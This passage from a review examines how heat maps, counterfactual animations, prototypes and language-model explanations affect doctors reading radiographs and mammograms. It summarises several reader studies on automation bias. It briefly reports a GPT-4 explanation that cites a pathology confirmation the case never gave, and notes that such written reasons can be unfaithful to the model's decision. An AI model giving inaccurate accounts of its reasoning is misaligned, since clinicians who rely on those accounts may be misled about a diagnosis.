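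Rudin's alternative for images is a network with a prototype layer, which learns parts of the training images that are typical of each class. The network classifies a new image by comparing its parts with these prototypes and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. In Rudin's example, it identifies a clay-colored sparrow by comparing the bird's head, throat, feathers and lower body with those of sparrows in the training images. A similar network for radiographs could mark an opacity and show the doctor a matching patch from an earlier patient with pneumonia.

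A network that compared a patch of the radiograph with a patch from an earlier patient would give more of a reason than a map does, and the comparison would be part of the computation instead of something added later. But it would still not show how the two patches are alike. They might both show air-filled airways, or they might only be equally white or come from the same scanner. The earlier patient's diagnosis also doesn't establish the new patient's. MedicalPatchNet, which scores each square of a radiograph separately, has a similar limit, because its map does not show what the network recognized in a square.

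Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. For radiographs, either rule would depend on what counts as interpretable, and Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of the term.

### The map as a pointer

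Some defenders of heat maps argue that a map only has to direct the reader to evidence that the reader can judge. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* gives the example of a program that predicts a high-risk tumour and highlights a region of abnormal cells. The pathologist can look at those cells and decide whether they fit the prediction. The review adds that this does not make the model fully transparent.

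A class activation map works well when the hard part is finding the abnormality. If the map leads a doctor to the faint edge of a collapsed lung, the doctor can recognize the pneumothorax directly, and how the network came to flag it matters much less. But when the doctor can already see an opacity in the right lower lung and the hard part is deciding what it is, a map that points to it adds very little.

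*Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* makes a similar distinction. It argues that clinicians don't need to understand every step of a network whose output they can verify by eye, such as the outline of an organ, but that they need to understand much more if the network gives a diagnosis or a prognosis. A flag for a pneumothorax with a clearly visible edge is close to the first case, and a flag for pneumonia is closer to the second.

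Others doubt that doctors need an explanation of each output. The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024) describes a review of whether good decisions require explanations of individual predictions. Grote, a philosopher, considers opacity a problem only so far as it hinders ensuring that a model works on new patients or helping clinicians and machines decide well together. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* compares explanations made afterwards with interpretable models and with reliabilism, which bases trust in a model on its reliability. A commentary in *The Lancet* is more favourable to explanations. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Can explainable AI defeat the black box problem in medicine?*, the commentary's view is that they can partly solve the problem of opacity by helping physicians understand how a program reached its decision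 and what biases may have affected it. A class activation map could reveal a bias towards a marker in the corner of a radiograph, but it couldn't show whether the network had mistaken lung collapse for an infection.

The most widely supported guidance lets each project decide whether its tool needs explanations. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) presents 30 practices for trustworthy AI in healthcare, which 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on. An earlier version, *FUTURE-AI* (2023), tells developers to decide this with users, along with what the explanations are for. Its examples are outlining a structure, where explanations are unnecessary, and diagnosis, where they are critical. Developers should then test whether the explanations are correct, and after that how they affect users' satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance. They should also watch for over-reliance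 and for explanations that raise confidence unreasonably.

The 2023 version defines explainability as "clinically meaningful information about the logic behind the AI decisions" and lists heat maps as a suitable format for clinicians. A class activation map by itself hardly meets that definition, because it shows a location but not the logic. The guideline also puts more weight on deciding about explanations than on testing them. For tools that are ready for use, it "highly recommends" 26 of the 30 practices and only "recommends" the other four, which include testing the explanations.

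*Evaluating Explainability* proposes a similar order of tests in a framework tried on heat maps for mammograms. Developers first check an explanation's consistency, plausibility and fidelity on existing data. Only explanations that do well are then tested for usefulness, by having people perform a task with them. This order saves readers' time, but an explanation can do well on all four tests without showing why an opacity is pneumonia.

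### Images that show what would change the score

A counterfactual image shows how a radiograph would have to look for the classifier to give a different score. It can reveal which feature affects the score as well as where that feature is. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that physicians may find these contrastive explanations particularly interesting because they could help reconstruct how a person would have reasoned. That reconstruction could also mislead physicians, since the network may have produced its score differently.

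Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, turn counterfactual images into a short animation in which the finding fades from the radiograph. Their method adds an autoencoder to an existing classifier. This is a pair of networks: an encoder E that compresses the radiograph x into a shorter list of numbers, z, and a decoder D that rebuilds the image from the list. The software calculates how the classifier's output f would change with each number in the list, and moves the list in that direction:

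z(λ) = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x(λ) = D(z(λ))

Positive values of λ raise the output and negative values lower it. The animation runs from a 30% decrease to a 5% increase. Software could also lower the output by changing the pixels directly, but the changes would usually be too faint for a person to see. The decoder has learned to generate radiographs, so it tends to produce visible changes, such as a smaller heart.

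In one group of errors, the classifier had mistaken a port, a small device under the skin through which patients receive drugs, for a mass. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a later abstract about the same experiment, describes how the animation shrank the port. A class activation map might have coloured the same area, but the doctor would have had to guess whether the network was responding to the port or to the tissue around it. For the opacity in the right lower lung, an animation that lowered the atelectasis score by moving the diaphragm down would suggest that the network had used the loss of lung volume.

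However, the animation is an indirect view of the computation, because it can only show features that the decoder can draw. When Cohen and colleagues passed radiographs through the autoencoder without changing them, the classifiers' outputs fell by an average of 0.12 for images with the finding and 0.04 for images without it. The autoencoder had therefore removed some of what the classifiers used before the animation began. The decoder may also change features together because they usually occur together, even if the classifier uses only one of them.

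The length of the compressed list also affects the animations. With a long list, they showed spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease. With a shorter list, they changed the size of the heart, but if the list was too short, small features such as the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues judged these settings partly by how the animations looked, which favours plausibility. In the randomization test, however, their method's maps lost their resemblance to the originals faster than those of three gradient-based methods, so the maps do depend on what the classifier learned.

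Cohen and colleagues then asked two radiologists to rate their confidence in 240 predictions, covering six findings, on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists rated each prediction twice, once with the animation and its heat map, and once with plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The study did not include class activation maps.

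| Change in confidence with the animation | Correct predictions | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six findings | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 |

The animations made the radiologists slightly more confident in correct predictions, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.01), but did not significantly change their confidence in false positives overall (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for false positives and were concerned about overconfidence, though they note that some labels may have been wrong. The results for masses look better, but they are the best of six findings, each with 20 correct and 20 wrong predictions.

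The radiologists' comments were more encouraging. They found the animations more intuitive than the gradient maps. After seeing dozens of pneumothorax predictions, one radiologist was convinced that the classifier sometimes made them just because of a chest tube.

Rudin also objects that counterfactual explanations don't help people combine a model's output with information the model lacks. Suppose the patient with the opacity has no fever. The animation may show that the classifier used the air-filled airways, but not how much the absence of fever should lower the probability of pneumonia.

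### Written reasons from language models

A language model can write the kind of reason that a radiologist would give. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text helps. In the study, 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, so the study did not cover radiographs. The advice came from GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

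A control group worked without advice. The other radiologists received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
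|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The step-by-step group did best, but its advice was also right in one more case out of 20 than the brief advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the brief diagnosis and 77.6% without advice. They found no significant effect of the step-by-step format in these cases. They note that this comparison drops the cases where the advice made the largest difference, and that the step-by-step group still did better in a regression that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. It is therefore uncertain how much of the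 gain came from the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct, but their data on how often radiologists followed the advice only weakly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief advice, and the rate differed greatly only with the list. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the step-by-step explanation was also right and in 94.0% if it was wrong. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, errors in it should have made them less willing to agree. But these comparisons rest on few cases, because the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four.

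The paper's example shows how convincing a written reason can be. The patient has a mass in one eye and signs of cancer elsewhere, and the model correctly diagnoses a melanoma of the eye that has spread. One of its reasons is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description gives no pathology result, only that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. The description also mentions the masses, so the model could have written its whole explanation without using the images.

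Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision and then do little to help verify its reasoning. Written reasons still have an advantage over maps because a doctor can check their statements against the image. If a program writes that the opacity contains air-filled airways and that the diaphragm is in its normal position, the doctor can look for both. If both statements are true, they support pneumonia whatever the program actually used. But a program that had relied on a hospital's marker could produce the same sentence, and text written by a separate language model to explain a classifier's flag is at best a second opinion on the image.

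## Whether maps help readers reject wrong outputs

To test whether a heat map helps a doctor notice that a classifier is wrong, researchers show clinicians some incorrect outputs, with and without a map, and count how often the clinicians accept them. The tendency to accept them is called automation bias. Most of the evidence comes from four experiments. In all of them a model computed the maps, so a map could be as poor as the output it came with, unlike a box drawn by an expert.

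A map that makes readers suspicious of every output would lead them to reject more wrong ones, but it can also make their decisions worse overall. In an invented example, a program gives 100 outputs, 70 of them right, and a doctor accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The doctor then makes the correct decision 71 times. If maps lower both rates by ten percentage points, the doctor accepts 12 wrong outputs instead of 15 but rejects 21 right ones instead of 14, and the number of correct decisions falls to 67. To help, maps have to lower trust in wrong outputs by more than they lower trust in right ones, or wrong outputs have to be very common.

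### Models that judged age instead of pneumonia

In the largest of the experiments, the map had an unusually good chance of exposing a fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Each clinician saw nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. A case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to have caused the respiratory failure.

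According to The Hospitalist, clinicians saw the first two cases without a model, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps over the radiographs.

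Each clinician saw only one of the three kinds of bias listed in the trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third for COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the radiograph. Each model's predictions for the other two diagnoses stayed normal.

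The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of the maps. The standard model's map, for a patient with pneumonia, covers part of a lung. The biased model's map, for a patient without pneumonia, covers the collarbones, the chest bones and the spine. The biased model had learned to estimate age, partly from bone density, and the researchers presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed the second patient with pneumonia.

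With the accuracies that AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports, the results were:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| No model (baseline for everyone) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The standard model raised accuracy over the baseline by 2.9 percentage points without maps (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and by 4.4 points with them (2.0 to 6.9). These intervals overlap so much that the extra 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, is 2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2).

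Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the maps did not mitigate the harm, which is a slightly stronger claim than the interval supports. The maps clearly failed to fully restore the clinicians' accuracy, but their effect could have been anything from a small additional loss to the recovery of more than half of the 11.3 points lost.

The result is still discouraging, at least for the age model, because its map correctly showed that the evidence lay outside the lungs, which is what defenders of heat maps hope a map will do. The other two biases may have been harder to see, since the filter, for example, changed the whole radiograph. The main figures combine all three biases.

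Several things could have kept clinicians from acting on a map that highlighted the collarbones. In the trial, 66.7% of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many had no reason to connect the coloured bones with age. A high likelihood of pneumonia is also plausible for an 80-year-old who can't breathe. Seeing where the colour is isn't enough, because, as Jabbour told the University of Michigan, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

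### Good and poor explanations of right and wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) rated the quality of every explanation, so they could compare what readers did when a wrong output came with a poor map and with a good one.

The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest radiographs but without a specialist qualification in radiology. Each read 80 radiographs, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's advice alone, the advice with a Grad-CAM map, the advice with a written explanation, or the advice with both. The advice was a single finding, such as "pneumonia", which participants rated as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Each participant saw the conditions in random order. The researchers told them that each condition used a different model, though the same DenseNet classified all the images. Participants who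 finished in the top 20% received double pay.

The maps came from a 7 by 7 grid. The text came from a language model attached to the same network and trained on sentences from radiology reports. The model received the classifier's answer before writing the explanation, so if the answer was pneumonia, it would write an explanation supporting pneumonia whether or not the patient had it.

Three radiologists judged whether each piece of advice was right, and rated from 1 to 7 how much of the explanation was clinically correct. From 160 rated cases the researchers chose 80, with advice that was right 70% of the time. They then divided the explanations at the median rating:

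| | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly rated explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| Well-rated explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

In one revealing case, the model wrongly suggested atelectasis, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the error. In a misleading case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air spaces of the lung. The radiologists had rated its explanations highly, and more participants agreed with the model when they saw those explanations than when they saw the advice alone. When a finding is correct, a confusing explanation can make a doctor reject it, while a convincing one supports it.

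Kayser and colleagues point out that the ratings do not measure faithfulness. A faithful map that highlights the collarbones would therefore still get a low rating for pneumonia, and it would count as revealing if the advice was wrong.

Over all 80 cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared only when the researchers separated the cases.

When only one of the map and the advice was correct, making the case misleading or confusing, maps lowered participants' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Kayser and colleagues write that participants would have been better off without an explanation in such cases. Maps combined with text lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

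When the explanation and the advice agreed in correctness, participants who saw both a map and text did best. The statistical model put accuracy with text alone at 76.5%, and the reported differences give the other three values:

| Explanation | Accuracy in revealing and convincing cases |
|---|---|
| Text | 76.5% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Map | 79.1% |
| Map and text | 83.6% |

A map alone therefore gained only about 1.8 points over no explanation in the favourable cases, but lost 4.9 points in the unfavourable ones. Map and text together gained 6.3 points. The paper also reports a 4.3-point gain for the combination, without naming the comparison. After a correction for the number of tests, some differences were no longer significant, but the advantage of map and text in the favourable cases remained.

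Text alone led to over-reliance. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. If the text was also well rated, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than participants who had no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with a map, because participants accepted poor text more readily than a poor map.

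Part of the effect of text was to raise agreement in general. Participants agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time when it came with text, and 63.8% of the time on average in the other conditions. Maps compare well with text on wrong advice mainly because text did badly. Kayser and colleagues do not report that maps did better than no explanation when the advice was wrong.

Participants' preferences were nearly the reverse of this. In the final survey, they ranked text first on average and maps last, slightly below no explanation. They thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though it was the same model. Yet when they had correctly rejected the advice, they rated worse maps as more useful. This fits the idea that readers can take an incoherent map as a warning. Participants also took longer with explanations, averaging 36.0 seconds per radiograph without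 one, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

In practice, a doctor doesn't know which of the four groups a case belongs to. Radiologists sorted the cases after judging the advice. Maps would help on balance if a classifier gave good ones whenever it was right and poor ones whenever it was wrong. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations for wrong advice got much lower ratings, but this partly follows from how the ratings were defined, since a map can hardly be a clinically correct explanation of a finding that isn't there. The enrichment measure of Chapagai and colleagues, which doesn't depend on such ratings, mostly failed to separate right flags from wrong ones.

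The sample of wrong advice is also small, at about 24 radiographs (30% of 80 cases), and the researchers divided these again by the quality of the explanation. With 85 participants, the averages for those radiographs are quite precise, but another two dozen radiographs might give a different result.

### Altered recommendations on mammograms

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the most favourable result, which comes from a study in Milan by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammography examinations three times, first unaided, then with a model's recommendation, and then with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM map. At least a month passed between sessions.

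The recommendations used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another examination some months later, while category 4 means "suspicious" and usually leads to a biopsy. The researchers moved 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. An error of this size can change the patient's care without looking absurd.

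In some cases the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding. In others, the radiologist decided first and could then revise. For these, the researchers counted how often the radiologist changed a correct first answer to match a wrong recommendation.

| | Recommendation alone | With Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown first: followed the error | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
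| Recommendation shown second: revised towards the error | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

After statistical adjustment, the odds that readers followed a wrong recommendation were 0.56 times as high with maps as without them when the recommendation came first (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), and 0.61 times as high when it came second (0.48 to 0.78). The raw counts give ratios of about 0.38 and 0.41, so the effect is considerably smaller after adjustment, but still large.

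The least experienced radiologists followed the error most often. In recommendation-first cases, they did so 41.7% of the time without maps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced radiologists had a rate of 30.0% without maps, and with maps they still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. Each of these groups had only two people, so a single cautious or trusting reader could have changed the figures considerably.

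For recommendations the researchers hadn't altered, radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with both recommendations and maps, so it is unlikely that they were simply rejecting everything. But this comparison includes the benefit of the recommendations themselves, so we can't tell from it whether the maps made radiologists more or less willing to accept correct advice.

The order of the sessions could have produced part of the halving even if the maps did not help expose errors. When the radiologists saw the maps, they were reading the same examinations for the third time and had already spent a session with a model that was often one category off. They may have remembered some cases despite the month in between, or become more sceptical of the model. Either would have lowered the rate in the last session, with or without maps.

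The way the errors arose also matters. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the recommendations but mentions no new maps. If the maps stayed the same, each one still explained the model's original recommendation. Suppose the network put a mass in category 4 because of its spiky edge, and the researchers changed the displayed category to 3. The radiologist would see a recommendation that called the mass probably benign, next to a map that highlighted the spiky edge in red and so still showed some of the evidence for category 4.

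That can't happen when the classifier itself is wrong, because the map then shows the evidence for the error. If Pesapane and colleagues left the maps unchanged, their result would have little bearing on such mistakes. It would apply better to a fault later in the software, such as a program that displays the wrong category after the network has computed the right one.

It is hard to say how much the unchanged maps could have revealed. After rescaling, the maps for a category 3 mass and a category 4 mass can both show a red patch in the same place. If so, the map would not contradict the altered recommendation, and the order of the sessions would be the more likely explanation.

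### Heat maps without a prediction

An earlier study of mammograms found no benefit from heat maps alone. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) gave four radiologists 200 cropped images of BI-RADS 4 masses. Biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant and 101 benign. A ResNet-50 classified the same images with an AUROC of 0.80. The software made the heat maps by covering one part of the image after another and recording how much the network's prediction changed, so they were not class activation maps.

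The radiologists classified the images twice without help, six weeks apart. Immediately after the second reading of each image, they saw the heat map, then the network's prediction, then its certainty, and they could change their answer at each step.

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Heat map | 75.3% |
| Heat map, prediction and certainty | 77.8% |

The heat map alone improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.839), or about two readings in 800. All three kinds of help together improved it by 2.8 points (p = 0.045). The changes the radiologists made based on the heat map alone were wrong 55% of the time; Jungmann and colleagues give 37% for comparison.

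The radiologists saw the heat map before the prediction, so they did not yet have an output to reject. When a map of a mass has no "benign" or "malignant" label, the reader has to guess which diagnosis the coloured area supports. These maps mostly coloured the border between the mass and the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found this unintuitive at first, though a border is relevant to both diagnoses.

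The later steps can't isolate the map's effect either, because nobody saw the prediction and certainty without the map. The gain of 2.8 points may have come entirely from the prediction and certainty. The radiologists said that a certainty of 70 to 80% together with a plausible heat map persuaded them to revise their first answer. Their account describes how a map can increase trust in an output, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the maps did so mainly for correct outputs.

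A smaller piece of evidence points against heat maps. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each kind of explanation. Across all kinds, about half trusted the incorrect diagnoses, and they gave the most false answers with heat maps. They did best with a box and a written report together, but 32% of those answers were still false and another 20% were partly false. Each kind of explanation was tested with only one incorrect diagnosis, so a difficult case could make any of them look bad.

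### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| Study | Readers | Source of the wrong outputs | Order | Effect of the map when the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Models with a built-in bias | Separate groups with and without maps | 2.3 points more accurate, not significant |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | The classifier's own errors | Random for each reader | Helpful or harmful depending on the quality of the map |
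| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | Recommendations moved by one category | Maps in the last session | Followed the error half as often |
| Jungmann and colleagues | 4 radiologists | The classifier's own errors | Map before prediction | Not measured separately |

The two trials may disagree less than they appear to. If maps had undone half of the damage in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, they would have raised accuracy with the biased models by about 5.7 points, which is within the confidence interval (upper limit 7.2). A halving like the one in Milan is therefore possible in the American data too, though the best estimate is much lower, at about a fifth. The comparison is rough because one team measured accuracy and the other counted decisions that followed the error.

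Differences in readers' expertise might explain the differing results, but no team tested this directly by giving the same maps and the same errors to specialists and non-specialists. A breast radiologist knows what a suspicious mass looks like and can judge whether a red patch lies on one. A hospital doctor with a radiograph, laboratory results and a sick patient may only glance at the map. The results within the Milan study don't fit this explanation neatly, since the absolute reduction in errors was largest for the least experienced radiologists, though they had more errors to avoid and were still specialists. Jungmann and colleagues also tested radiologists and saw no gain from the map alone.

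Knowing how models fail is different from being skilled at reading images. A reader who doesn't know that a network can estimate age from bones may take coloured collarbones for a harmless flaw in the picture. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists will need to understand how a model fails in their own patients and how it affects their perception. None of the four experiments tested the effect of this knowledge, though an experiment could do so easily by explaining shortcuts to half of the participants beforehand.

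Whether a map helps readers reject a wrong output probably depends heavily on the type of error. A biased model errs because of something it can detect in the image, and a faithful map can show where. When researchers have shifted a recommendation by one category, the error doesn't come from the network, so the map can't show its cause. A classifier's own errors vary. When it wrongly flags pneumonia, the map may mark the corner of the film or an effusion that could pass for pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that readers would have a fair chance of catching the first error, but that the second would mislead them. Theirs is the only experiment that can compare good maps with poor ones for the same kind of error.

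The number of readers matters less than it seems, because the number of images also limits the results. The Milan study had 180 decisions in each cell of its table, from only six people. Kayser and colleagues had about 500 readings of wrong advice per condition, but from about 24 radiographs. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the halving in Milan, given how many fewer errors the radiologists followed. But a larger version of the same study would have the same problem with the order, so it would estimate the same mixture of effects more precisely.

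Only the two experiments that assigned the maps or the order at random can show that the explanations themselves caused a difference. Jabbour and colleagues' trial found that maps made little difference on average, with a wide margin of error. Kayser and colleagues' experiment found that text alone increased reliance on wrong advice compared with maps. The Milan study needs to be repeated with half of the radiologists doing the session with maps first, and with errors that the model itself made. A third group could see maps taken from other patients. If those radiologists also followed fewer errors, the benefit would come from stopping to look at a picture, whatever it showed.

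## How marked regions change readers' speed, agreement and search

A mark on a radiograph draws the reader's eye to one place, whether it is a red patch from a class activation map, a circle from a trained detector or an arrow drawn by a radiologist. The reader then judges the label partly by what is there. Most experiments on these effects used marks made by experts or commercial products. These are usually tidier than class activation maps, so the results show how a well-placed mark affects a reader.

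### Boxes compared with example radiographs

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest radiographs with advice from an invented program, which diagnosed six correctly and two incorrectly.

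Some physicians saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical radiograph of the same diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the program had found the two similar. Three radiologists on the team, not a model, made all of these explanations, including the ones for the wrong diagnoses.

| Physicians' accuracy | With a box | With an example radiograph |
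|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes had a statistically significant advantage of 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right. Physicians did badly with both kinds of explanation when the advice was wrong, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Nobody read the radiographs without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better or worse than no mark.

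The comparison for wrong advice may also have been too small to detect a real difference. Each physician received only two wrong diagnoses, so there were 191 readings with boxes and 238 with examples, compared with 583 and 723 for right advice. Treating the readings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so boxes could have done considerable harm without the experiment showing it.

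Prinster and colleagues also measured what they call simple trust, roughly how closely the physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. If full agreement counts as 100, a physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, and one who takes 25 seconds scores 4. Quick rejection gives a large negative score, and a slow decision either way gives a score near 0. The researchers describe high values as "reliance without verification". Boxes raised simple trust for both right and wrong advice.

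However, the measure combines agreement with speed, and an example radiograph takes time to look at. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and about 23 seconds on advice with an example. Some of the higher "trust" in advice with a box may mean only that physicians had less to look at. This is especially likely for wrong advice, where accuracy was nearly the same in both groups. If physicians accept wrong advice sooner, that is still a concern, because they have less time to notice the error.

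The physicians did not seem aware of any of this. The type of explanation had no significant effect on their confidence or on how useful they found the advice.

When the program's advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the program reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists distrusted examples shown with low confidence. But the researchers also drew tighter boxes when confidence was high, so the non-radiologists may have been responding to the tighter boxes rather than the reported confidence.

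### Arrows compared with no mark

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared advice with and without marks on the image. Each of 223 physicians reviewed eight chest radiographs, with advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. Four of the eight, chosen at random, also had arrows pointing to the area on which the diagnosis was based. A senior radiologist had placed the arrows, and all of the advice was correct. The analysis covers six cases, because one radiograph was normal and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

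Arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.120).

This doesn't show that arrows help only non-radiologists. The two gains are fairly similar, and the study's statistical model did not test whether they differed. Radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from a program. Arrows seem to have helped radiologists substantially too on the hardest case.

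In this study, Gaube and colleagues asked the physicians whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, which was always right, and counted agreement as accurate. The 5.7-point gain in accuracy therefore means that non-radiologists agreed more often when there was an arrow. If an arrow has the same effect on wrong advice, it will lower accuracy. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would have followed wrong advice too, because physicians in their earlier study often did.

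### When an overlay does not help

Adding arrows to written advice gained a few points, but in another study an image overlay had no measurable benefit. *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) tested ten radiologists on finding nodules and masses in 140 radiographs, 81 from patients with a nodule confirmed by tissue samples and 59 from patients shown to be normal by CT. The radiologists were helped by three versions of Annalise's chest product. The AUROC here is calculated from the radiologists' own answers.

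| What the radiologists saw | AUROC | p, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Only the plain text improved the radiologists' performance, yet eight of the ten preferred the version with the overlay. Preference and benefit also differed in Kayser and colleagues' experiment with Grad-CAM maps, where participants ranked text first although it led to over-reliance.

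The poor result can't be attributed to the overlay, because no radiologist saw text and an overlay without the confidence score, and the AUROC was already low when the score was the only addition. The results with the score also seem to have varied a lot between readers or cases, since a fall of 0.05 was far from significant while a rise of 0.05 with text was highly significant.

The time limit may also have mattered. Radiologists who saw text, a number and an overlay had 25 seconds per radiograph, the same as those who saw only text. The overlay might have done better without a limit, but the study gives no evidence that showing the location improved detection.

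### Where readers look

Eye tracking can show how a mark affects where the reader looks before deciding. A camera tracks infrared light reflected from the eyes and records each fixation, a moment when the gaze rests on one spot.

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, tracked 12 breast screening radiologists as they read mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The AI program was Transpara, a commercial product. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, it marks calcifications with diamonds and soft tissue lesions with circles. Each marked region has a score from 1 to 100 for how suspicious it is.

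| | Unaided | With the program | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

The radiologists looked longer at the lesion and less at the rest of the breast, but they did not find the lesion sooner. One likely reason is that they often had a chance to find it on their own before the marks appeared. A figure caption in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) indicates that the marks appeared only when a radiologist switched them on.

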